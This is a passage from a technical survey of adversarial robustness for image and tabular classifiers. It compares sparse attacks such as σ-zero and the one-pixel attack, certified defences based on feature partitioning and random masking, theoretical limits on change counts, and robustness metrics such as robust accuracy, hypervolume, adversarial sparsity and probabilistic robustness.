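| MNIST, M2 | 24; 51%; 0.22 s | 89; 29%; 0.71 s | 9; 98%; 0.31 s |
| CIFAR-10, C1 | 26; 49%; 0.59 s | 16; 66%; 4.68 s | 11; 77%; 0.73 s |
| CIFAR-10, C3 | 52; 27%; 0.24 s | 34; 36%; 5.28 s | 32; 39%; 0.43 s |
| ImageNet, I1 | 12; 63%; 0.73 s | 7; 78%; 232 s | 5; 83%; 1.18 s |
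| ImageNet, I4 | 58; 40%; 4.28 s | 31; 47%; 178 s | 23; 51%; 5.72 s |

σ-zero found the smallest median on all six networks, at close to the speed of FMN. The two MNIST rows matter most for anyone comparing defences. By Brendel and Bethge's attack, M2 looks more than four times as strong as M1 (89 changes against 19). By σ-zero, M2 is the weaker of the two (9 against 16). Since every figure is an upper bound, the smaller one for each network replaces the larger, and the evaluator who had only the older attack would have ranked the two the wrong way round on the present evidence.

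σ-zero doesn't always find the minimum either. On another CIFAR-10 network, an attack called Sparse-PGD fooled 84.64% of images within 50 changes and σ-zero fooled 82.72%, so σ-zero must have missed an attack of that size on at least 1.9% of the images. It also depends on gradients, so gradient masking can inflate its counts. And it counts colour values rather than pixels, so its 11 changes on C1 might touch anything from 4 to 11 pixels.

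### Lower bounds from a vote over separate groups

A developer can design a model to make a certificate easy to prove. In *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020) split the features into separate groups, trained one decision tree on each group, and let the trees vote.

Suppose that $n_c$ trees vote for the correct class and $n_o$ for the other class. Each feature belongs to one group, so changing it can affect only one tree. At worst that tree switches sides, which takes a vote from the correct class and gives it to the other, and the lead shrinks by 2. After $k$ changes the lead is at least $n_c - n_o - 2k$, so the correct class still wins if

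$$k < \frac{n_c - n_o}{2}.$$

If all 15 groups vote correctly, the lead is 15 and the vote withstands 7 changed features. If 12 vote correctly and 3 don't, the lead is 9 and the vote withstands 4 changes. The proof needs no search, works for any kind of model inside the groups, and holds no matter what the attacker knows.

Under this rule, meeting Cohen's target of 10 would require 21 separate buckets to vote unanimously. The rule cannot certify his six-bucket design, because its small networks share inputs.

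With more groups, each tree has fewer features to use. Dividing the 57 features of a spam dataset among 21 trees gives each tree fewer than three on average. Calzavara and colleagues partly compensate for this by repeating the random split several times and pooling all the trees. On that dataset, with 11 groups and nine repetitions, accuracy was 86% without an attack, 83% when the attacker could change one feature and 77% when the attacker could change two. The corresponding figures for an ordinary random forest were 96%, 58% and 18%. These figures are exact because a tree only compares a feature with fixed thresholds, so Calzavara and colleagues could try every change that made a difference.

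They also calculated how much of this accuracy they could certify without trying the alterations. For each input, they counted how many trees used each feature on the input's path, and assumed that changing a feature would turn all of those trees against the correct answer. On a breast-cancer dataset with 11 groups, the certified accuracy against two changes was 89.2%, and the true accuracy was 90.0%. With three groups, the certified accuracy was 0% and the true accuracy was 67%. Three groups guarantee a correct majority against only one change, since two changes can reach two thirds of the trees. Enough of those trees often keep their correct answers to save the vote, but the certificate doesn't count them.

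### Lower bounds from random masking

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, get a certificate without fixed groups. Their system hides all but a few randomly chosen pixels and classifies what is left. It repeats this thousands of times, choosing new pixels each time, and returns the most common answer. This is a form of randomised smoothing with masks instead of noise.

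Let the image have $d$ pixels, of which each mask leaves $s$ visible, and let the attacker change $k$. A mask that hides all the changed pixels produces exactly the same picture as before the attack, and therefore the same answer. Only masks that leave at least one changed pixel visible can give a different answer, and the share of such masks is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-k}{s} \bigg/ \binom{d}{s}.$$

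If the correct class won a share $p$ of the masks before the attack, it still wins at least $p - \Delta$ afterwards. The answer can't change as long as $p - \Delta$ is above one half.

For MNIST, suppose $d = 784$, $s = 45$, and the correct class wins 96% of the masks. With 10 changed pixels, $\Delta$ is 0.448, so the correct class still wins at least 51.2% of the masks. With 11, $\Delta$ is 0.480 and the guaranteed share drops to 48.0%, which is below half, so the certificate is 10 pixels. The same counting argument applies to words or tokens.

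Nobody can run every possible mask, so Levine and Feizi estimate $p$ from 10,000 random ones and use a lower bound that holds with 95% confidence. Their certificates therefore have a small chance of error, which more samples can reduce. If the vote is too close to determine a winner, the system abstains.

Enough pixels must be visible for the system to classify images accurately, but few enough that most masks hide the changed pixels. With 5 visible pixels, the system classified only 32% of MNIST images correctly. With 100, it reached 98.75%, but the changed pixels were visible in so many masks that the median certificate was only 4 pixels. The highest median was 8 pixels, with 45 visible pixels and 96.7% accuracy. On ImageNet, the highest median was 16 pixels, but accuracy was 61%, compared with about 76% for the same kind of network without masking.

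Which defence has the better certificate can also depend on the number of changes. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) proposes a classifier called Box-NN and reports better certificates than masking on MNIST at most change counts, but not all. A median certificate gives only one point on each defence's curve of certified accuracy against number of changes, so it doesn't show where the curves cross.

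### How far apart the bounds are

Levine and Feizi's MNIST classifier with 45 visible pixels has both a lower and an upper bound on the number of pixel changes needed to change its prediction. The median certificate was 8 pixels, and the median successful attack changed 31. An image certified for 8 changes needs at least 9 before its prediction can change, so the true median should lie between 9 and 31.

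Both the lower and upper bounds could change. With 45 visible pixels, $\Delta$ passes one half at 12 changes, so even an image on which every mask gives the right answer can't get a certificate above 11, however many changes it would take to flip the answer. The upper bound comes from a black-box attack on 275 images. Levine and Feizi chose that attack partly because their classifier can't supply gradients directly. A white-box attack designed for masking might need far fewer than 31 pixels. They also counted an abstention as a success for the attacker, so an attacker who wants a definite wrong label may need slightly more.

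Two defences can be ranked by minimum change count only when their possible ranges do not overlap. The masked classifier's median is between 9 and 31 pixels, allowing for some sampling error. The same black-box attack changed a median of only 4 pixels on a network trained to resist L∞ changes, so the masked classifier has the higher minimum, and no future attack on it can reverse that. Against the best earlier defence in Levine and Feizi's comparison, the attack needed a median of 22 pixels. That defence has no certificate, so its true median could be anything from 1 to 22, which overlaps with 9 to 31. The masked classifier might need up to 30 more changes than the earlier defence or up to 13 fewer, so an evaluator can claim only that it did better against this one attack.

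When the medians don't show which of two defences is stronger, an evaluator can compare the defences' bounds image by image. The evaluator can then report the share of images on which each defence is provably stronger, and the share on which the bounds don't settle which is stronger.

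## How few changes are enough in theory and in practice?

Whether 9 or 31 pixels is a high count depends on how many changes a good model could withstand. Theorists have two partial answers, one based on the size of the input and the other on the number of classes.

### Strings of random bits

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, studied inputs that are strings of $n$ bits, with every string equally likely. They proved that if a classifier gets 1% of the strings wrong, an attacker who may change about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ bits can turn half of all strings into ones the classifier gets wrong. This holds for any task and any kind of classifier.

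The proof depends only on the set of strings that the classifier gets wrong. An attacker with $r$ changes can reach this set from every string within $r$ changes of it, so the defender wants as few strings as possible to be that close. The isoperimetric inequality for bit strings, a result from the 1960s, shows that a Hamming ball has the fewest strings nearby of any set of its size. A Hamming ball contains every string within a certain number of changes of one central string. The result is similar to the fact that a disc has the shortest edge of any shape with its area.

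If the ball is centred on the string of all zeros, it contains the strings with the fewest ones. For $n = 10{,}000$, the number of ones in a random string averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2 = 50$.

- The 1% of strings with the fewest ones have at most about 4,884, which is 2.33 standard deviations below the average.
- An attacker can turn $r$ ones into zeros, and so reach the ball from any string with at most $4{,}884 + r$ ones.
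- Half of all strings have at most 5,000 ones, so 116 changes are enough for half of them.

In general, raising the error from a share $\mu$ to a share $\mu'$ takes at most about

$$r \approx \frac{\sqrt{n}}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(\mu') - \Phi^{-1}(\mu)\right]$$

changes, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the average. This is accurate for large $n$. For every $n$, Diochnos and colleagues prove a looser limit of $1.52\sqrt{n}$, or 152 changes in the example. With a million bits instead of 10,000, the number of changes rises from 116 to about 1,160, but the share of the input that the attacker must alter falls from 1.2% to 0.12%.

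"Wrong" here means wrong about the altered string, whether or not the output has changed. Diochnos and colleagues show that making a classifier wrong can take far fewer changes than flipping its output. Suppose the right answer is "yes" only when 20 particular bits out of 100 are all 1, but a classifier has learned to require all 100. About 50 bits of a random string are 0, so the attacker needs about 50 changes to get a "yes". But only about ten of those zeros are among the 20 bits that matter, and once the attacker changes them, the right answer is "yes" and the classifier still outputs "no". Counting the changes needed to flip the output makes the classifier look stronger than it is, because about 40 of the 50 are to bits it should have ignored.

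A perfect classifier makes no errors, so the theorem does not apply to it. But the same inequality limits how many changes it can take to flip any classifier's output. If a classifier answers "yes" to half of the 10,000-bit strings and "no" to the other half, then for either answer, 99% of all strings are within about 116 bit changes of a string that gets it. The hardest such classifier to flip is a majority vote of the bits, which takes only about 40 changes on average. A classifier that checks whether the number of ones is even can be flipped by changing any single bit.

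### About one change per class

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, argue that an attacker can make a network with $m$ classes output any chosen class by changing about $m$ input elements, however many elements the input has. Their argument concerns ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, so within a small region of inputs each class's score is a weighted sum of the input elements plus a constant.

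Take two classes, A and B, and two elements that the attacker may change by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. The attacker wants A's score to fall by 3 and B's to rise by 1. If the weights are 1 and 2 for A, and 3 and 1 for B, the attacker solves

$$\delta_1 + 2\delta_2 = -3, \qquad 3\delta_1 + \delta_2 = 1,$$

which gives $\delta_1 = 1$ and $\delta_2 = -2$. With $m$ classes there are $m$ equations, so $m$ elements are normally enough.

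A large change takes the input into other regions, where the weights are different. Shamir and colleagues deal with this as follows:

- Pick any input that the network already assigns to the target class, and record how the scores change along the straight line from the original input to it.
- Return to the original input, choose $m$ elements, and freeze the rest.
- Solve the equations to move the scores along the recorded path until the input reaches the edge of its region.
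- Solve them again with the new region's weights, still changing only the same $m$ elements, and continue to the end of the path.

Every step changes the same $m$ elements, so the whole search counts as $m$ changes, though its many small steps could add up to a large L2 distance. The method can also get stuck when following the new region's weights would move the input straight back across the boundary. Changing one extra element gives the attacker a choice of directions, which usually lets the search continue and raises the estimate to $m + 1$. Shamir and colleagues have no proof that the search always reaches the target, because its steps might keep shrinking before it gets there.

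In a test on a small MNIST network, the method changed the network's answer for an image of a 7 to each of the other nine digits by altering the same 11 pixels out of 784. It found no such attack with 10 pixels. Many runs with 11 pixels also failed, but the search restarts with new random choices, and the attack needs only one run to succeed.

The argument does not limit the size of each change. If the weights in the example were 1 and 1 for A, and 1 and 1.01 for B, the two elements would have almost the same effect, and the attacker would need $\delta_1 = -403$ and $\delta_2 = 400$. Changes that large are impossible if a pixel must stay between 0 and 1. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their analysis does not apply directly to images. They do not report how large the pixel changes were in the MNIST test, so the test does not establish that changing 11 pixels is enough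 in a valid image file.

A larger input can also need fewer changes because the size of each change is unlimited. Shamir and colleagues consider a model that applies 20 linear tests to its input, which allows about a million combinations of results. If the attacker moves one element far enough, its weights alone determine all 20 results. The input would need about a million elements for one of them to produce a chosen combination by chance. But changing two elements in different proportions can produce 40 combinations, and 250 elements form over 31,000 pairs. In trials with random weights, these pairs covered about 35% of all the combinations, and the share rose quickly with more elements. On bit strings, however, the limit grows with $\sqrt{n}$, because every bit flip changes the input by the same amount.

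The argument also needs scores that change gradually, which a vote doesn't have. The vote of 15 separate groups described earlier distinguishes two classes and withstands 7 changes when it is unanimous, whereas $m + 1$ would be 3. Shamir and colleagues suggest that added noise and filters with sudden jumps might also avoid the argument. They expected adversarial training to make no difference, since it changes neither the number of classes nor the piecewise linear structure. That may be true when pixel values are unlimited, but within the valid range σ-zero needed a median of 11 changes on one CIFAR-10 network and 32 on another, though both have ten classes.

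### Photographs and one-pixel attacks

Random bits shown as a picture look like static, and Diochnos and colleagues say their theorem does not cover images. Shafahi and colleagues proved a related result for pixel values between 0 and 1, which applies even to perfect classifiers. According to Shamir and colleagues, this result guarantees an untargeted attack that changes a number of pixels proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. But it assumes that the images of a class are not packed too tightly into a small part of the space of possible images.

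*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption for L2 distance. It fitted a box around the images of each class and wrote the box's volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32×32 pixels to 2.91 at 96×96, so the classes occupied a rapidly shrinking part of the space. At these values, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of an attack is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The boxes may be somewhat too small, because most of the images were flipped, cropped or otherwise altered copies of a much smaller set. Even so, the theorem gives little reason to expect easy attacks on photographs.

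Attacks on photographs can nevertheless succeed with a single change. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) limited the attack to one pixel, which could be given any colour. Their search starts with 400 candidates, each a position and a colour. It combines candidates to make new ones, and each new candidate replaces an old one if it does better. The search requires only the model's confidence scores.

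The one-pixel attack fooled three networks on 23%, 35% and 31% of the CIFAR-10 images they had classified correctly. On a noisier version of the dataset, it worked on 64% to 73%. On larger photographs from ImageNet, it fooled AlexNet on 16% of 150 images by changing one pixel in more than 51,000. The changes to the pixel's colour were large, averaging between 123 and 158 per colour channel on a scale of 0 to 255.

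Changing one pixel was therefore enough for about a quarter to a third of the ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It might be enough for some of the others too, because the search was far from exhaustive. Trying every colour on every pixel would take about 17 billion runs of the network per image. These networks are old, but research on the attack continues. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) cites versions for pathology slides and for systems that recognise facial expressions.

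### Why random changes seldom find the weak point

The attacker's choice of pixel can matter a great deal. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports a handwritten 2 in which only one of the 784 pixels can flip the network's output on its own, and a 7 in which 47 can. A tester who altered one random pixel of that 2 would have a 1 in 784 chance of picking the right one, and would still need a suitable value for it. The paper also reports pairs of pixels that flip an output together although neither can do so alone.

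Su and colleagues compared their search with random one-pixel changes on the noisier images. Random changes eventually fooled two of the networks on 50% and 42% of images, while the search fooled them on 69% and 73%. On the third network, random changes succeeded on only 16% of images and the search on 64%. An evaluator who relied on random changes would have thought the third network was by far the strongest, although the search did nearly as well against it as against the others.

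*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) explains how a model can withstand large random changes and still be fooled by small, deliberately chosen ones. In its example, each of two classes of data fills a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. The centres are $2\varepsilon$ apart along one axis, and the classifier checks only which side of the midpoint an input is on. The balls overlap heavily if $\varepsilon$ is small, but in high dimensions almost all of a ball's volume lies close to the plane through its centre perpendicular to that axis. A typical input is therefore about $\varepsilon$ from the boundary and on the correct side of it.

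With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $n = 10{,}000$, a step of about 0.05 straight towards the boundary flips the answer. A random step spreads its length over 10,000 directions, so a random step of length 1 typically moves the input only about 0.01 along the axis that matters, and half the time it moves away from the boundary. Random steps of this length, 20 times the length of the chosen step, flip the answer about once in 5,000 attempts. For data spread evenly through the balls, Sutton and colleagues prove that random changes of up to length $\delta$ succeed with probability at most

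$$\left(1 - \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\delta}\right)^2\right)^{n/2},$$

which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows.

They found the same pattern in networks that each distinguished two CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. For each image they could attack, they measured the length of the adversarial change, then made 2,000 random changes at 1, 2, 5 and 10 times that length. The networks still labelled most of these images correctly after every random change, even when the noise made the object hard for a person to recognise. Training with random noise did little to stop adversarial attacks and reduced accuracy considerably.

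Their measurements use the size of a change, but the same reasoning applies to the number of changes. Consider a majority vote over 10,000 bits, of which 5,050 are ones. An attacker who flips only ones can change the result with 51 flips. If the attacker instead flips 500 bits at random, about half the flips turn ones into zeros and the rest turn zeros into ones. These mostly cancel out, so the result changes only about 2% of the time. The number of random changes a model survives can therefore be many times the minimum number needed to change its result.

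### Larger images

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prepared the same pictures at four resolutions, from 64×64 to 400×400, to isolate the effect of input size. They trained 64 networks on each of three sets of pictures, using defences such as adversarial training for some of the networks. For every network, they measured the average squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, this change fell with increasing resolution, by about sixfold on photographs of food, 15-fold on seeds, and more than 20-fold on AI-generated pictures that the network had to match to their generators.

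Whether this makes the larger images easier to attack depends on how the change is measured. The 400×400 images have 39 times as many pixels, so a smaller change per pixel can still add up to a larger total change. For the same networks, the total L2 length of the attack rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. Enlarging a 64×64 attack along with the picture would have multiplied its length by 6.25, so the networks for larger images did have weaknesses that enlargement alone doesn't explain. One adversarially trained network for the AI-generated pictures was weaker by both measures, with the total length falling by about two thirds.

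Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the nature of the pictures or the design of the networks. They did not count changed pixels, so their results don't show whether the minimum number rises or falls with resolution.

### When a count is high

The fewest changes that alter a model's output should be compared with the number that would alter the correct answer. Removing "not" from "I am not interested" reverses its meaning, so a model that detects interest should change its output after that one edit. If it took five edits, that would be a fault. A person would still see a cat in a photograph after hundreds of its pixels had changed, so five is a low number for a model classifying that image.

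The size of the input and the permitted range of each element matter too. For random bits, the best average count of changes that any evenly split classifier can achieve is 40 with 10,000 bits and about 400 with a million. No such limit is known for photographs, so a model's result has to be compared with those of other models on the same images, in the same unit and for the same kind of attack. For example, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that forcing a chosen label took on average between two and four times the squared change of an untargeted attack.

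Cohen's target of 10 changes could be ambitious for some models and ordinary for others, since σ-zero already needed a median of more than 10 changes on four of the six image networks described earlier.

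## What other measures are used, and do they rank defences alike?

Researchers usually compare image defences by robust accuracy at a fixed budget, not by counting changes. From robust accuracy, a developer can see how many inputs the model would still classify correctly against an attacker with exactly that budget.

### Accuracy at one budget

The standard test is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of APGD, a gradient attack that adjusts its own step size. FAB searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the model misclassify it, and Square uses only the model's outputs. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

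In *RobustBench*, the main public leaderboard for defences, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues show how the score falls as attacks accumulate. They took 50 images from CIFAR-10, of which a defended model classified 46 correctly. The first version of APGD fooled the model on 19 of those, and the second on one of the remaining 27. That left 26 of the 50 images still classified correctly, or 52%. A simpler gradient attack on the same images had left 58%.

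The leaderboard accepts a defence only if its gradients are generally nonzero, its output is deterministic and it runs no optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these limits often only mask gradients. The ban on randomness seems to exclude classifiers like the random-masking one described earlier, though they acknowledge that some randomised defences come with proofs. For defences within the limits, they consider AutoAttack accurate enough in most cases, and they publish a lower figure if somebody finds a better attack.

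RobustBench's largest table covers CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. An undefended network classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and none after the attack. The leading defended network classifies 93.68% correctly before the attack and 73.71% after it. In late 2020, the highest accuracy after the attack was 65.87%.

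The leaderboard has changed little recently. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 defended models in this table, none published after 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the same leader. But Bunzel names a different network, MeanSparse, as the most robust, at 75.28%, while the leaderboard puts it second, at 73.10%. Bunzel's figures are for AutoAttack alone, whereas the leaderboard is meant to show the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, so a stronger attack may explain the lower figure. If so, the order of the top two depends on which attacks are counted.

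Robust accuracy doesn't measure how much a defence lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared the defended models with undefended networks of the same or a similar design and found that the defended models' accuracy on these images was 7.59 percentage points lower on average.

### Average distance and the area under the curve

An evaluator who doesn't know the attacker's budget can report the mean smallest distance, which is the average size of change the attacker needs, or the median, which is roughly the budget at which the attack succeeds on half the inputs. Both can be read from the robustness curve.

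Suppose there are $N$ inputs with smallest distances $d_1, \dots, d_N$. Input $i$ counts as robust at every budget below $d_i$ and at no budget from $d_i$ upwards. It therefore adds a strip of height $1/N$ and length $d_i$ to the area under the curve. Adding up the strips gives

$$\int_0^\infty \rho(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i,$$

so the area is the mean smallest distance. The five inputs used earlier, with distances of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, have a mean of 0.2. Their curve is at 80% up to a budget of 0.1, at 60% up to 0.2 and at 20% up to 0.5, and the area is 0.08 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.2.

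As with change counts, the mean has no finite value if even one input has no adversarial example. Evaluators can avoid this by stopping the curve at a maximum budget, which in effect records every longer distance as that budget.

The area also depends on the model's accuracy before the attack, so Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn against using it to compare models that start from different accuracies. Suppose that fooling either of two models takes a change of size 1 on every image it classifies correctly. If one starts at 90% accuracy and the other at 80%, their areas are 0.9 and 0.8. Dividing each area by the starting accuracy gives 1 for both, which is the mean distance over the correctly classified images. This division removes the penalty for mistakes made without an attack, so the evaluator should also report the starting accuracy.

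The σ-zero results in the earlier table show that distances can differ even when attack success rates are similar. Within 24 changes, the attack fooled the MNIST network M1 and the ImageNet network I1 on almost the same share of images, but the median number of changes was about three times as high for M1. These networks classify different kinds of image, so they aren't rival defences, but two rival defences could differ in the same way.

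### When two curves cross

In an invented example, half of defence P's inputs have a smallest distance of 1 and the other half have 9, while all of defence Q's inputs have a smallest distance of 4.

| Measure | P | Q | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean smallest distance | 5 | 4 | P |
| Robust accuracy at budget 2 | 50% | 100% | Q |
| Robust accuracy at budget 5 | 50% | 0% | P |
| Area under the curve up to budget 5 | 3 | 4 | Q |

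Q is better against an attacker whose budget is at least 1 but below 4, and P is better from 4 up to 9. The area under the curve favours Q if the evaluator stops the curve anywhere between 1 and 7, and P if the evaluator stops it later. The median doesn't settle which is better, because any number between 1 and 9 divides P's inputs in half. One extra input at distance 1 would make P's median 1, and one at distance 9 would make it 9.

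These measures disagree only when the curves cross. If one defence's curve is at or above the other's at every budget, its robust accuracy, mean distance and area under the curve up to any budget are all at least as high. Plotting both curves is therefore a better first step than choosing a summary number.

The robustness curves of real defences can cross. Each curve starts at the model's accuracy on unaltered images, which is 95.19% for the sixth-ranked network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard and 93.68% for the leader. At the standard budget of 8/255, the sixth-ranked network's accuracy is 69.71% and the leader's is 73.71%, so their curves cross somewhere between no attack and that budget.

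Defences can also be almost level at one budget and separate at another. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested two fast forms of adversarial training, N-FGSM and N-AAER, on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 22.68% for N-FGSM and 22.93% for N-AAER. At 32/255, it was 0.00% and 3.46%. (This is a comparison of training methods, since developers may train a new network for each budget, so the figures don't necessarily trace one network's curve.)

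OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) likewise found that testing too narrow a range of distortion sizes can reverse a conclusion about robustness. It recommends testing the widest range over which people can still recognise the images.

### One pair of filters, three distances

Even for a single email, the ranking can depend on how distance is measured. Of the two spam filters described earlier, one has a heavy word and five light ones, and the other has six equal weights. In this version of the example, the spammer can set each feature anywhere between 0 and 1, perhaps by partly disguising a word. The email with all six words scores 10 on both filters, so the spammer has to lower the score by 5.5 to reach the threshold of 4.5.

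L∞ distance is the largest change made to any single feature. To keep it as small as possible, the spammer lowers every feature by the same amount $t$, which lowers the score by $t$ times the sum of the weights. That sum is 10 for both filters, so $t$ is 0.55 for both, and they rank equally by L∞ distance.

The shortest change in L2 distance lowers each feature in proportion to its weight. Its length is 5.5 divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights:

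$$\frac{5.5}{\sqrt{5^2 + 5 \times 1^2}} \approx 1.00, \qquad \frac{5.5}{\sqrt{6 \times (10/6)^2}} \approx 1.35.$$

The even filter is about a third stronger by this distance. It is twice as strong by the number of changed features, since an attacker must change four features to evade it and only two to evade the other. Concentrating the weight on one word makes no difference to an attacker who can change every feature slightly, but it helps one who can change only a few. A robust-accuracy test with an L∞ budget would give both filters the same result on this email, whatever the budget.

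### How confident the model remains

Two models may both keep the right answer under attack while one is almost certain of it and the other barely favours it. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, proposed adversarial hypervolume to tell such models apart. They start from the margin, which is the model's confidence in the correct class minus its highest confidence in any other, with negative values set to 0. For each size of change $z$, let $F(z)$ be the smallest margin that an attacker can force. The hypervolume is the average of $F$ over all sizes up to the budget,

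$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_0^{\varepsilon} F(z)\, dz.$$

In practice, the hypervolume is the average of the margins measured under attacks at ten evenly spaced sizes. Two models that both fail at half the budget have the same smallest distance, but if one holds a margin of 0.9 until then and the other holds 0.2, their hypervolumes are 0.45 and 0.1.

On CIFAR-10 with L2 changes, two networks of the same design had almost the same average robust accuracy over ten runs (76.35% and 76.34%), but their hypervolumes were 0.7221 and 0.5891. With L∞ changes, two other networks ranked in opposite orders on the two measures. One had a robust accuracy of 72.35% and a hypervolume of 0.4286, while the other had 61.77% and 0.4993.

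A high hypervolume may only mean that a model is overconfident. When Guo and colleagues removed the computer-generated images from their training data, robust accuracy against L∞ changes fell from 54.70% to 40.84%, but the hypervolume rose from 0.4622 to 0.5626. A developer could get a similar rise without retraining. Classifiers compute a score for each class and convert the scores into confidences. Multiplying all the scores by 100 before the conversion pushes the confidences towards 0 and 1, but every answer stays the same, so every smallest distance does too.

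With a large enough multiplier, the margin stays near 1 until the answer changes, and the hypervolume approaches, but never exceeds, the area under the robustness curve up to $\varepsilon$, divided by $\varepsilon$. Hypervolume is therefore this normalised area minus a deduction for low confidence, which is useful only if the model's confidence is informative.

The attack in these experiments was also weaker than AutoAttack. The network that scored 72.35% appears to be the same one that the leaderboard lists at 67.31%, so the attack probably missed adversarial examples for about one image in 20.

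### How rare the successful changes are

Robust accuracy counts an input as broken if even one change within the budget succeeds, so it treats an input with a single adversarial example like an input with billions of them. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) point out that a defence could remove 99% of the successful changes around every input and still have a robust accuracy of 0%. Their alternative, adversarial sparsity, measures how much freedom an attacker needs to find a successful change.

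For L∞ changes, it works as follows:

- Move every colour value up or down by the full budget, choosing each direction at random.
- Put the values in a random order.
- Let the attacker choose new directions for the first $m$ values only, and find the smallest $m$ with which the attack succeeds.
- Repeat from about 100 random starts and average the results.

This differs from the minimum number of values an attack must change, because every value has already been changed before the attacker begins. For L2 changes, the attacker starts from a random direction, and the sparsity is the angle the attack must turn from that direction.

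A simple model shows how sparsity relates to the number of successful changes. An image with $n$ colour values has $2^n$ combinations of directions. Suppose that $k$ of these fool the model and that they are scattered at random. An attacker free to choose $m$ directions can reach $2^m$ combinations, of which about $k \cdot 2^m / 2^n$ succeed. This number reaches 1 when

$$m = n - \log_2 k,$$

so each extra point of sparsity means roughly half as many successful changes. Real adversarial examples aren't scattered at random, and Olivier and Raj warn that clusters can distort the measure.

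Some defences process an image before the network classifies it. Compressing each image as a JPEG raised a network's L∞ sparsity from 56.8 to 80.9, and smoothing each image raised it to 77.7. Robust accuracy was 0% with either defence and with none. Under the random model, JPEG compression made successful changes about 18 million times rarer, but the attack still found one for every image. Neither defence increased the sparsity for L2 changes.

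Hypervolume leads to a different conclusion about JPEG compression. Guo and colleagues found that compression lowered the hypervolume for L∞ changes from 0.0611 to 0.0001 on another undefended network. The two experiments used different networks and attacks, which may explain part of the disagreement. The 0.0001 is also strange, because 3.19% of the images survived the full budget, and a hypervolume that low would require their margins to average about 0.003 or less.

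Among networks with adversarial training, sparsity often falls as robust accuracy rises. One small network had a robust accuracy of 47.19% and an L∞ sparsity of 277, while a much larger one had 65.83% and 202. Olivier and Raj suggest that this is because they average sparsity only over the inputs that a model fails to protect. For example, if a defence fails on two inputs with sparsities of 100 and 300, its average is 200. If an improved version protects the second input completely and leaves the first unchanged, the average falls to 100, although the new version is at least as good on both inputs. Comparing two such models fairly requires averaging over the same inputs for both.

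### Random changes

Some developers worry more about a dirty lens than about an attacker. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a random change of limited size leaves a correct answer correct. For an input $x$ with label $y$ and random changes $\delta$ of radius up to $\gamma$, it is

$$\mathrm{PR}(x, \gamma) = \Pr\big[f(x + \delta) = y\big].$$

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, trained 229 models in 13 ways and compared this chance with robust accuracy under AutoAttack and other attacks. Three of their networks share a design and were trained on CIFAR-10. The random changes here are uniform noise.

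| Training | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Probabilistic robustness, radius 0.03 | Probabilistic robustness, radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

Random changes of radius 0.12 clearly separate the first two networks, but AutoAttack doesn't. At radius 0.03, the last two score almost the same on random changes, while their AutoAttack scores differ by 46 points. An evaluator who used only the smaller random changes might conclude that training with noise was as good as adversarial training, even though an attacker could fool the noise-trained model on every image.

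These percentages cover only the images that each network originally classified correctly. Multiplying them by accuracy gives the share of all images that a network gets right both before and after a random change. At radius 0.03, this share is about 93% for the network trained with noise and 84% for the adversarially trained one, which reverses their order. At radius 0.12, the adversarially trained network is ahead again, with 80% against 66%.

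The type of noise also matters. When Zhang and colleagues switched from uniform to Gaussian noise, the figure fell from 70.48% to 49.32%, although the stated radius was still 0.12. Adversarial training did better than training with noise under all three types of noise they tried, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by about ten points.

### Attacks that the developer did not train against

A developer who trains a model to resist L∞ changes may later face an attacker who bends the image or adds artificial fog. OpenAI's measure for this case, Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR), compares the model with one that its developer trained against the new attack. The evaluator averages each model's accuracy over several sizes of change and computes

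$$\mathrm{UAR} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average accuracy of the tested model}}{\text{average accuracy of the model trained against this attack}}.$$

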